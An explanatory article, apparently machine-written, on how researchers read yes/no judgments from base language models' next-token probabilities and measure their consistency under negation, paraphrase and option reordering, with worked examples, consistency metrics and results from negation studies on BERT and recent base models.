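# How consistent are base models' yes/no judgments when the question is negated, reworded or reordered?

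## What is a yes/no judgment from a base model?

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Researchers ask such models questions about facts, morals and how an AI system would act, and infer the model's judgment from the probabilities it gives to answers such as "yes" and "no". Those probabilities often change when someone negates or rewords the question or reorders the options, so it is unclear whether they reflect a judgment.

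Developers who build assistants on top of base models would like to know which leanings the models already had. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona, and they found that pretraining text about AI shifts this prior. A leaning for or against a position counts as a stance only if it stays the same across equivalent ways of asking, because a leaning that reverses when the wording changes reflects the prompt more than the model.

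### A model that continues text

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes this sequence and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands or more comes next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, describe this probability, P(token | context), as the fundamental unit of what a language model computes. To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

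Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in later stages it learns to favour the answers that people or other AI systems prefer. An assistant still works by next-token probabilities, but training has concentrated them on replies. When a base model is given the text "Is Bokaro in India?", an answer is one plausible continuation, but so is a second quiz question or the rest of a forum post that contains the question.

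Evaluators therefore tend to treat base and tuned models differently. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than a hundred languages, has tuned models write a reply but scores base models on the probability they give each candidate solution. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses option probabilities to compare base models with their tuned versions, on the grounds that base models cannot reliably write out answers on a rating scale. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on opinion questions and started every training route with supervised fine-tuning, because it teaches a model to put an option number where the answer belongs.

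### Reading off the answer

The usual procedure avoids the problem by ending the prompt where the answer would go. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the standard form for surveys, which is "Question:" and the question, then the options on separate lines, then "Answer:". The researcher runs the model once, without sampling a reply, and looks up the probability of each permitted answer as the next token.

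The lookup is complicated because a vocabulary usually has several tokens for the same answer, such as "Yes", "yes" and either of them with a leading space. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all the variants of each answer and ignores all other tokens. Laubrock also weights each answer by the probability that the word ends there, to avoid counting the probability of "Nothing" towards "No". *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) scores only the exact strings YES and NO.

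Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different spellings can change which answer is most probable. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the example of an option with two spellings at 0.25 each, which total 0.50, more than the 0.40 of an option with a single spelling. A program that always wrote the most probable token would still write the option with the single spelling.

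Suppose the sums for some question come out at P(Yes) = 0.12 and P(No) = 0.08. The rest is arithmetic:

- Answer share: 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. This is the part of the model's probability that falls on the permitted answers taken together.
- Rescaled "yes": 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. Rescaling divides each answer by the answer share, so that the permitted answers sum to one.
- Log-odds: ln(0.12 / 0.08) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Zero means no preference, and a negative value means a preference for "no".

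The last two numbers are equivalent, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.41)) = 0.60. Log-odds are more useful for measuring changes, because probabilities are compressed near 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) compares individual questions on the log-odds scale for this reason. It measures moral verdicts at 741 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different points in training.

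The 0.60 is the probability that the next token is "yes", given that it is one of the two permitted words. The model's overall probability of producing "yes" is 0.12. *Positions Are Not Facts* makes the same distinction for its own score, which is also rescaled over two strings.

The right number depends on the purpose. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring 26 small base models on questions with known answers. As a signal of training progress, the raw probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other metrics. Raw probability would be a poor measure of a model's stance, because it can rise when the model gets better at the answer format without changing its leaning. If further training moved P(Yes) from 0.12 to 0.54 and P(No) from 0.08 to 0.36, the raw probability of "yes" would more than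 quadruple, but the rescaled value would still be 0.60.

### What a low answer share does to the 0.60

In the worked example, 0.80 of the probability is on other tokens. Some of it may be on a line break or "The", which don't indicate an answer, and some may be on "Definitely" or "Wrong", which effectively do. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of the same answer compete for a fixed amount of probability, so the permitted wording can lose even when its meaning has the most support.

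Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the missing probability cannot change the winner if it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. In their illustration, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, so the gap is 0.20 and only 0.10 is missing. Even if all of the missing probability belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still win. In the yes/no example, however, the gap is only 0.04 and 0.80 is missing. The result would reverse if other ways of saying no had slightly more than 0.04 and other ways of saying yes had none.

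If only two answers are permitted, the condition is 1 − (a + b) < a − b, where a is the larger probability and b the smaller. This simplifies to a > 0.5, so the leading answer must hold more than half of all the probability. The condition always fails if the answer share, a + b, is 0.50 or less. If the two answers split that share 60:40, it must be above 0.83.

This is a worst case because it assumes that all the remaining probability would go to the losing answer. In practice, researchers accept a lower answer share. Laubrock excluded conditions with an answer share below 30% from the main statistical comparisons. That cutoff is a convention and doesn't guarantee that the leading answer would stay ahead, but some real results do fall below it. The base versions of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, put only 18–32% of their probability on "True" and "False" when the prompt asked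 about the truth of a statement.

A low share also makes the rescaled number more sensitive to small shifts in probability. If 0.03 moves from "Yes" to "No" in the example, the values become 0.09 and 0.11, so the rescaled "yes" drops from 0.60 to 0.45 and the verdict changes to "no". If the model had started from 0.60 and 0.40, with no probability on other tokens, the same shift would have lowered "yes" only to 0.57.

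Wiegreffe and colleagues found that printing the options in the prompt, or putting a few solved examples before the question, raises the answer share a great deal. But a high share is weak evidence of a good judgment. On one exam-style benchmark, printing the options raised the average share from 0% to 67% even when the prompt left out the question, and adding the question raised it only about three points more. Two of the three base models they tried, both from the GPT-3 era, were most accurate when the share was lowest. Solved examples have another drawback for moral questions, because their answers may sway the model's judgment. Laubrock varied the label of the last example from one set to the next because that label is known to affect the result.

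A low answer share is a reason to distrust the 0.60, but a high one shows only that the model picked up the format.

### Three formats

The procedure so far has used answer words, "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false". The main alternative is lettered options, where the prompt lists "A. Yes" and "B. No" and the researcher compares the probabilities of "A" and "B". This makes each answer a single, unmistakable token. The drawback is that the model must also connect each letter with the text beside it, which small base models are bad at. Qian and colleagues compared lettered options with scoring the full answer text, judging each format by how steadily scores rose during training, how far scores were from chance and how stable the model rankings were. At 2 billion parameters, the full-text format won 76% of its comparisons and the lettered format 20%. For three larger models, of 7 to 9 billion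 parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%, though three models is a small sample.

They also tested a hybrid, in which the prompt shows the options without letters and the researcher scores the text of each option. A question that ends "Answer with one word (True or False)" is of this kind, because the prompt shows both words and the model doesn't have to match letters to options.

The last format uses the probability the model assigns to a whole sentence instead of asking a question. This is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (or the sum of the logarithms). In Hu and Levy's grammar example, one can compare the probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", or show the model one of these and ask, yes or no, whether it is good English. The two methods often disagreed. Direct comparison did as well or better overall, and the methods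 agreed less as prompts became less like plain next-word prediction. Most of their six models had some post-training, so this is indirect evidence about base models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that the added demand of making a judgment hides more of the ability of smaller models.

Sentence likelihood is biased toward short strings, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual corrections, which divide the log-probability by the length in tokens or bytes. Sentence likelihood is also biased toward common phrases. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, describes a correction that compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a bare "Answer:".

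*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) identifies that the method conflates how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of language, and no correction fully removes this problem. It is particularly troublesome for negation, because a negated sentence such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" can be true even though hardly anyone would have a reason to write it.

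### A moral question and a factual statement

Two items illustrate the changes of wording. The factual one comes from Laubrock, who used a public collection of 748 pairs of true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India". Laubrock's negated set also changes the country, so the negated version, "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is true as well. Adding only "not" would make the original statement false, which is a cleaner contrast here.

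The moral item comes from Huang and Cai. A narrator bakes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and, because of the allergy, uses peanuts instead of chocolate chips. Huang and Cai compare the words "wrong" and "acceptable", but the case is easy to put as a yes/no question. The question opens with the clumsy "Is it true that" because, in ordinary English, "no" in reply to "Was it not wrong?" could mean either that it was wrong or that it wasn't.

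| Form | Moral question | Answer supporting "it was wrong" | Factual statement | Answer supporting "it is in India" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is it true that the narrator's action was morally wrong? (Yes or No) | Yes | The city of Bokaro is in India. (True or False) | True |
| Negation | Is it true that the narrator's action was not morally wrong? (Yes or No) | No | The city of Bokaro is not in India. (True or False) | False |
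| Paraphrase | Is it true that the narrator did something immoral? (Yes or No) | Yes | Bokaro is an Indian city. (True or False) | True |
| Swapped order | Is it true that the narrator's action was morally wrong? (No or Yes) | Yes | The city of Bokaro is in India. (False or True) | True |

The columns of supporting answers matter because the same answer can support opposite positions, depending on how the question is worded. A position's endorsement probability is the rescaled probability of the answer that supports it. If the original moral question yields the worked example's probabilities, 0.12 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no", the endorsement probability of "it was wrong" is 0.60. In the negated question, "no" supports "it was wrong", so the same two probabilities give an endorsement probability of 0.40, and the output now favors the opposite position.

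## How is consistency measured?

Researchers have several ways to score a conflict like the one in the worked example, where "yes" got 0.60 for both the moral question and its negation. The same models can rank differently depending on the measure, so it helps to know what each measure leaves out.

### The negation sum

Let P(S) be the rescaled probability of "yes" to "Is it true that S?", and P(not-S) the same for the negated question. Exactly one of the two statements is true. If the numbers express degrees of belief, then

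P(S) + P(not-S) = 1

In the worked example, the sum is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. The rule applies only to rescaled values. The raw probabilities of "yes" were both 0.12, and their sum of 0.24 mostly reflects the low answer share.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) summarises this error over many pairs in three ways. The mean absolute violation, the average of |P(S) + P(not-S) − 1|, measures the size of the error. The signed mean is the same average without the absolute value, and it shows the error's direction, with positive values indicating a lean towards "yes". The same-side rate is the share of pairs in which both probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5, so a program with its cutoff there would accept both the statement and its negation or reject both. The signed mean can mislead on its own because opposite errors cancel, so a pair that sums to 1.30 and a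 pair that sums to 0.70 give a signed mean of zero.

The sum doesn't show which answer the model favours, or whether it favours one. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.5 and 0.5 all pass because each pair adds up to 1.

### Contradictories and contraries

The rule also depends on how the researcher writes the opposite statement. *Negation and Opposition*, a handbook chapter, distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which can both be false but cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" as contradictories. "She is sitting" and "She is standing" are contraries, since she may be lying down.

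"Approve" and "oppose" are contraries too, because a neutral person can truthfully reject both. For contraries the rule weakens to

P(approve) + P(oppose) ≤ 1

A sum above one is still a contradiction. A sum below one is ambiguous, since it could come from inconsistency or from neutrality.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses "approve" and "oppose" as "intended complements", assuming that someone who must answer yes or no will treat them as opposites. Huang concedes that forced yes/no answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency.

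Other everyday opposites have a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) adds the average percentages that 19 models attach to the two words of a pair such as "likely" and "unlikely", then subtracts 100. Exact opposites would give zero. The models' results are not exactly zero, but they are closer to it than people's. Inserting "not" after "Is it true that" is clumsier but gives an exact negation, and Li and colleagues word their questions this way.

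### The flip pair

A flip pair consists of two forms of a question that differ in one feature which should not change the position endorsed. Huang derives two numbers from it. Let p+ be the endorsement probability when "yes" supports the position, and p− the endorsement probability when "no" supports it. Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

The stance estimate is z, and b is the pull of the feature that changed, here the word "yes". Both range from −1 to 1.

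Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when the question is whether it approves of an action, and 0.70 when the question is whether it opposes it. The position is approval, so p+ = 0.80. In the second question "no" supports approval, so p− = 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Then

- z = 0.80 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.10, a slight leaning towards approval. It corresponds to an average endorsement probability of 0.55.
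- b = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, half of the largest possible pull towards "yes".

A researcher would have reported 80% support using only the "approve" question and 30% using only the "oppose" question.

For a negated question, b equals the signed error in the negation sum, since 0.80 + 0.70 − 1 is also 0.50. The flip pair also gives z, but the researcher has to group the answers by the position they support. Entering the two "yes" probabilities, 0.80 and 0.70, as p+ and p− would give z = 0.50 and b = 0.10, which swaps the stance and the pull.

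Contraries are a problem here too. A neutral person who answers "no" to both questions has p+ = 0 and p− = 1, so z = 0 and b = −1. This z fairly describes neutrality, but b indicates the strongest possible pull towards "no", even though the person's answers are entirely coherent.

Another difficulty is that b can combine several causes. If the prompt ends "(Yes or No)", the model could favor "yes" because of the word itself or because it is printed first. Huang separates these effects by repeating the flip pair with the options in the other order. If b is 0.50 with "yes" first and 0.30 with "no" first, the effect of the word is half the sum, 0.40, and the effect of being first is half the difference, 0.10. The effect of the word could still include a tendency to affirm, so Huang uses neutral labels such as A and B to separate the two.

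The pull also doesn't cancel out of z completely, because probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. For example, a model with no pull might give log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73, both to "yes" on a question and to "no" on its negation, so z = 0.46. A pull of 2 log-odds towards "yes" changes these log-odds to 3 and −1, or probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, and z drops to 0.22. The sign of z is still right, but the stance looks about half as strong. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, the original value. This method suits base models because researchers can usually read their probabilities directly.

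### Agreement between top answers

Paraphrases usually come in sets of more than two, so they can be compared in pairs. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested early fill-in-the-blank models on prompts such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on", and checked whether the most probable answer was the same. The score is the share of pairs that agree, out of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs that n wordings produce.

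Five wordings make ten pairs. If four wordings get "yes" and one gets "no", six pairs agree, for a score of 60%. A split of three to two scores 40%, the lowest possible score with two answers and five wordings. A model that answered by coin flip would average 50%. Elazar and colleagues had their models choose from longer lists of candidates, where chance agreement is much lower, so 60% on their test is further above chance than 60% on yes/no questions.

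The score also doesn't measure how far each probability is from 0.5, so a change from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a disagreement but a change from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. Nor does it measure accuracy. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of fact in question. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, while BERT-large, one of the better models they tried, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate.

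### Divergence between answer distributions

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions, so it does take margins into account. For distributions P and Q over the permitted answers, let M be their average. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log₂[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c) / M(c)]

where each sum runs over the answers c. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if one is certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no".

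Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to "yes" and 0.45 to "no" under one wording, and these probabilities are swapped under a paraphrase. The average is 0.50 for each answer. The divergence is about 0.007 bits, under one percent of the maximum, even though the top answer has reversed.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, use this measure to compare base and fine-tuned models. They first convert each "yes" or "no" into support for or opposition to a topic. They also considered the entropy of the top answers, a standard measure of how mixed a list is, but entropy is the same for two opposite answers whether the model gave them with low or high confidence. It also falls slowly as agreement rises, and is still about half its maximum when eight of nine wordings agree.

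For more than two wordings they find a centroid C, the distribution with the lowest average divergence from all the others, and then report that average:

D(P₁, …, Pₙ) = (1/n) Σ JS(C, Pᵢ)

Moore and colleagues give the maximum as about 0.46 for two answers and 0.56 for three. These figures match the square root of the formula computed with natural logarithms, not the formula in bits, which has a maximum of about 0.31 for two answers. The published scores are therefore probably square roots, which enlarge small differences. The 0.55/0.45 reversal would score about 0.035 on that scale, or 8% of the maximum.

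Divergence doesn't measure the direction in which answers change, so it can't distinguish random variation from a type of wording that always pushes answers towards "yes". Identical answers score zero whether they are right, wrong or evenly split between "yes" and "no".

### Every member of the set correct

If the questions have known answers, a researcher can require the model to answer the whole set correctly. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reports this as group consistency on CondaQA, a dataset of questions about passages that contain a negation. Each passage has three edited versions. One paraphrases the negated sentence, one changes which part of the sentence the negation applies to, and one removes the negation. The score is the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions.

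BERT-large answered 48.5% of individual questions correctly but got all four answers right in only 3.6% of full groups, slightly below the 5.5% expected if its errors were independent. It was right on both the original passage and the paraphrase for 45.7% of questions, close to its accuracy on single passages, but on both the original and the version without the negation for only 13.6%. These results suggest that its full-group score was low because it often gave the same answer whether or not the negation was there.

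Elazar and colleagues applied a similar rule to paraphrases, counting a fact only if the model gave the right answer for every wording. This lowered BERT-large's accuracy from 48.1% to 29.5%.

Under group consistency, a group of four questions fails whether one answer is wrong or all four are, and larger groups are harder to pass. The measure also requires known correct answers. For a contested moral question, the nearest equivalent is to require that all the answers support the same position, without checking whether that position is right.

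### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the measures to five hypothetical models. Each model gets a true statement, a paraphrase of it and its negation, so the right answers are "yes", "yes" and "no".

| Model | Probability of "yes": original, paraphrase, negation | Same top answer for the paraphrase? | Divergence from the paraphrase (bits) | Negation sum | z for the negation pair | All three right? |
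|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | No | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.10 | No |
| Always "yes" | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | Yes | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | No |
| Evenly split | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Tie | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | No |
| Unsteady but one-sided | 0.95, 0.65, 0.05 | Yes | 0.112 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Firm | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Yes |

The unsteady model scores better than the wavering one on top-answer agreement, but its divergence is about 15 times as large. Agreement is more useful to someone who will act on a yes/no verdict, because it captures reversals, while divergence is more useful for tracking a leaning through training, because it captures the size of the shift.

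A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent when a question is reworded, but as inconsistent as possible when it is negated. In a study that only reworded questions, it would score as well as a model with firm judgments.

The evenly split model passes both the divergence test and the sum test even though it gives yes and no equal probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could similarly pass their own test by giving each of three labels a probability of 1/3 on every item. Reporting z next to the consistency score distinguishes the evenly split model, whose z is 0, from the firm one, whose z is 0.90. On questions with known answers, reporting accuracy serves the same purpose.

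### Saturation

A small b can mean that the wording has little influence on the model. It can also mean that the model was so far from its tipping point, where it would be equally likely to take either side, that a large push made no visible difference. Huang calls the second case saturation, and separates the two with a logistic curve:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's stance on a particular question, from −1 to 1, with the tipping point at 0. The susceptibility m is how far the wording shifts the stance. The decisiveness s is the width of the transition from rejecting to endorsing. A small s means the answer jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the stance crosses the tipping point.

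Suppose a model has m = 0.20 and s = 0.20. On a question where it has no leaning (θ = 0), its flip pair is 0.73 and 0.27, so b = 0.46. On a question where it has a strong leaning (θ = 0.8), the pair is 0.99 and 0.95, so b = 0.04. A second model with the same s but m = 0.02 is ten times less susceptible. At θ = 0, its flip pair is 0.525 and 0.475, so b = 0.05. Judged by b alone, the first model looks slightly more robust on the question where it has a strong leaning than the second does on a question where it has none.

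To fit the curve, Huang first estimates θ without any yes/no questions. The model rates how acceptable an action and its alternative are under 24 combinations of scale and wording, and θ is the average difference between the two ratings. A least-squares fit over all the dilemmas then gives m and s. Most of the information comes from dilemmas near the tipping point, so a test with only easy questions measures susceptibility poorly.

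Three assistants with small average pulls show why the fit is useful. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning turned off, was near its tipping point on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet its m for the answer word was only about −0.03. This is good evidence of low susceptibility, although the 95% interval (−0.12 to 0.09) allows a moderate effect. Gemini 3 Flash was near its tipping point on only three dilemmas, and in the fit its small average came from two large pushes in opposite directions, one from the answer word and one from the printed order. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data constrain m only loosely.

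The fit assumes that one curve holds for every question and that the two forms have equal and opposite effects. It also relies on written ratings, which base models don't produce reliably, though their token probabilities can partly substitute for them. Under the same curve, the log-odds of p+ and p− are (θ + m)/s and (θ − m)/s, so half the difference is m/s, whatever the stance. For the susceptible model above, the log-odds are 1 and −1 on the question without a leaning and 5 and 3 on the question with a strong one. Half the difference is 1 in both cases, compared with 0.1 for the robust model.

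This shortcut gives only the ratio of m to s, not their separate values. It is also fragile near probabilities of 0 and 1, where a tiny change in probability is a large change in log-odds. Li and colleagues had to limit probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 before taking log-odds, and narrowing the range to between 0.05 and 0.95 reduced the difference between their two systems from 1.74 to 1.24. They put more trust in a comparison limited to pairs where both systems gave the original statement similar probabilities.

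### Do model probabilities obey the probability axioms?

The negation sum is one of many rules that follow from the axioms of probability. Several groups tested such rules in 2026, but mostly on assistants or specialised products, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

Li and colleagues compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that they ran as an assistant. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability of the next token, and by 0.122 when they had the model write out a probability. With the next-token method, Qwen favoured "no" and rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.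 With written probabilities, it slightly favoured "yes". Since the model and the statements were the same, part of the incoherence must come from the readout, the step that turns information inside the model into an answer. Next-token probability is also the usual readout for base models.

Passing the negation test did not guarantee coherence elsewhere. Jev's probabilities for the three labels should have summed to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. The sum of Qwen's next-token probabilities for the labels averaged 0.71.

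Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability on seven frontier models. The law links a direct answer to one built up from cases:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

The probability of a claim should equal the average of its probabilities given a careful source and given a careless one, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then measured the gap in log-odds between the claim's probability and the weighted average. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models passed simpler checks almost everywhere, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one.

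Potash also repeated some items in three wordings, to separate gaps that persist across wordings from gaps that depend on the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GLM, which was not distinguishable from zero. Averaging over wordings would remove much of GLM's inconsistency but little of Gemini's. A single flip pair cannot reveal this difference, so it is better to use several pairs per question.

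Models break some consistency rules much more often than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five assistants rated "A and B" as more probable than A alone on 0–10% of items. On dose-response questions, where the probability should move in one direction as the dose rises, it moved the wrong way in about 28–33% of cases.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a framework closer to the base-model setting. It treats each next-token prediction as the proposition that the token is a valid completion of the text so far, and checks sets of these propositions against logical constraints. The model never has to state a probability in words.

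## Do base models tell a statement from its negation?

A flip pair built on negation is only useful if the word "not" affects how the model handles the sentence. Early language models often behaved as if the word weren't there. Some recent base models still do, while others handle short negated statements almost without error. The published results look more contradictory than they are, because researchers have used three different tests:

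- In a completion test, the model continues "A robin is not a", and the researcher checks whether a true ending such as "tree" is more probable than the false ending "bird".
- In a truth judgment, the model gets a whole sentence, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and answers "True" or "False".
- In a reversed evaluation, the model answers whether someone should do something and, separately, whether they should not.

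A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", so even a model that predicts ordinary text very well could fail the completion test. A truth judgment requires the model to combine a fact with the "not" and then connect the result to an answer word. A reversed evaluation has no agreed right answer, so researchers can only check whether the two answers are consistent. Answering "no" to both versions isn't necessarily inconsistent, because "should" and "should not" are contraries, and both can be false when an action is permissible but not required.

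### Completing a negated sentence

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, ran the best-known completion test on BERT, an early fill-in-the-blank model. The main set had 72 simple sentences, which paired each of 18 nouns with a right and a wrong category, with and without "not". Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones. The larger model's top five words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

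The sentences came from a 1983 experiment on people, which recorded a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that reflects how well the word fits. By that measure too, "bird" fit better than "tree" after "A robin is not a", though the participants presumably knew that robins are birds. People's fast expectations about the next word can therefore differ from what they would say if asked, which is a reason not to treat the completion test as a test of belief.

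Ettinger also tried sentences someone might plausibly say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". When these were negated, BERT-large gave the true ending the higher probability 100% of the time and BERT-base 87.5%. On less natural negated sentences, such as those about whether vitamins are "not very bad", both scored 0%. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests only eight sentences per condition, but a drop from 100% to 0% is hard to attribute to chance. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself made the difference and thinks the natural statements were more frequent in the training text. The model's top four predictions after "quitting isn't very" still included both "easy" and "difficult".

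Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same problem with factual knowledge. They took a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions called LAMA and negated them by hand. BERT often gave "Havana" for both "The capital of Cuba is" and "The capital of Cuba is not".

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, reran this test on BERT-base. Averaged over four sources of questions, BERT's first guess made the negated sentence false 9% of the time. The rate is low partly because BERT often failed to complete the original sentence correctly. On questions drawn from Wikidata, its first guess was right for 29% of the original sentences and made 21% of the negated ones false. On commonsense questions, the figures were 16% and 2%.

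Adding "not" sometimes changed BERT's probabilities even when its first guess stayed the same, but the effect was unreliable. For "iOS is developed by", adding "not" left the top three companies and their probabilities unchanged. For "Charles Nodier died in", it lowered the probability of "Paris" from about 0.26 to 0.09, though "Paris" still came first. For "Mac OS is developed by", it raised the probability of "Apple" from about 0.15 to 0.27.

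### Why associated words outweigh "not"

The usual explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to rely on whatever best narrows down the next word. "Robin" makes "bird" far more likely, whereas "not" rules out one category and leaves almost every other noun possible. Ettinger argues that a model trained only to predict may never learn what "not" means, because negation often fails to produce a clear prediction. In *Thunder-NUBench*, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that models learn word meanings from the surrounding text, and "good" and "not good" appear in much the same contexts.

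If this is right, a different training signal should help, and Hosseini and colleagues found that it did. They generated negated sentences from Wikipedia automatically and showed BERT each one after its affirmative version. When the first sentence was "Humans have a rational soul", training lowered the probability of "soul" in "Humans do not have a rational ___". Training on 20,000 such examples, plus others to preserve what BERT had already learned, cut the average error on the negated questions from 9% to 4% and left accuracy on the originals about the same.

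This is good evidence that the original failure was not a fixed limit of the model. It is weaker evidence that BERT learned negation, since the training also rewards simply avoiding the most obvious word after "not".

BERT is much smaller than current base models and reads the text on both sides of a blank, so its results may not carry over. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 evaluation that also found insensitivity to negation in GPT-3 and similar models, with larger models sometimes worse. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) replaces the open-ended blank with 81 pairs of positive and negative questions, such as "What is an animal that is not an amphibian?" It tests base models of about 7 billion parameters, chosen to exclude the effects of later tuning.

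### Judging a negated statement true or false

The most detailed evidence on truth judgments comes from Laubrock, who tested six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and their post-trained versions. Laubrock used the plain and negated city statements and a third set of plain statements about diverse facts, also with 748 matched pairs. In the negated set, the true "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is paired with the false "The city of Bokaro is not in India".

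In each prompt, Laubrock asked whether the following statement was true or false, gave the statement, requested a one-word answer and ended with "Answer:". Laubrock then calculated the log-odds of "True" against "False" and averaged them over both orders of the options in the prompt.

The main measure is how well these log-odds separate true statements from false ones. Take one true and one false statement at random. How often does the true one have the higher log-odds of "True"? Guessing gives 50%, a perfect ordering gives 100%, and a result below 50% means that the model tends to order the statements backwards. If A is this proportion, Laubrock reports

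d′ = √2 · z(A)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A d′ of zero is chance, and with 748 pairs the highest value the method can give is 4.54. The table shows d′ for the negated statements, with the corresponding proportion in brackets.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 (over 99.9%) | no checkpoint released | 4.54 (over 99.9%) |
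| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 (over 99.9%) | 3.77 (99.6%) | 3.80 (99.6%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 (91.8%) | no checkpoint released | 4.54 (over 99.9%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 (71.4%) | 3.36 (99.1%) | 3.10 (98.6%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 (51.7%) | no checkpoint released | 3.46 (99.3%) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 (26.7%) | 4.54 (over 99.9%) | 4.54 (over 99.9%) |

The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 separated true from false almost perfectly, so pretraining can be enough to learn the distinction. Apertus got the order backwards, tending to give the false statement "Bokaro is not in India" higher log-odds of "True" than the true statement "Bokaro is not in China". This is the same mistake as completing "A robin is not a" with "bird". Size doesn't explain the difference, since OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both have about 7 billion parameters. Laubrock suggests that the pretraining data of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 included text resembling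 instructions, which is plausible, but he didn't test it.

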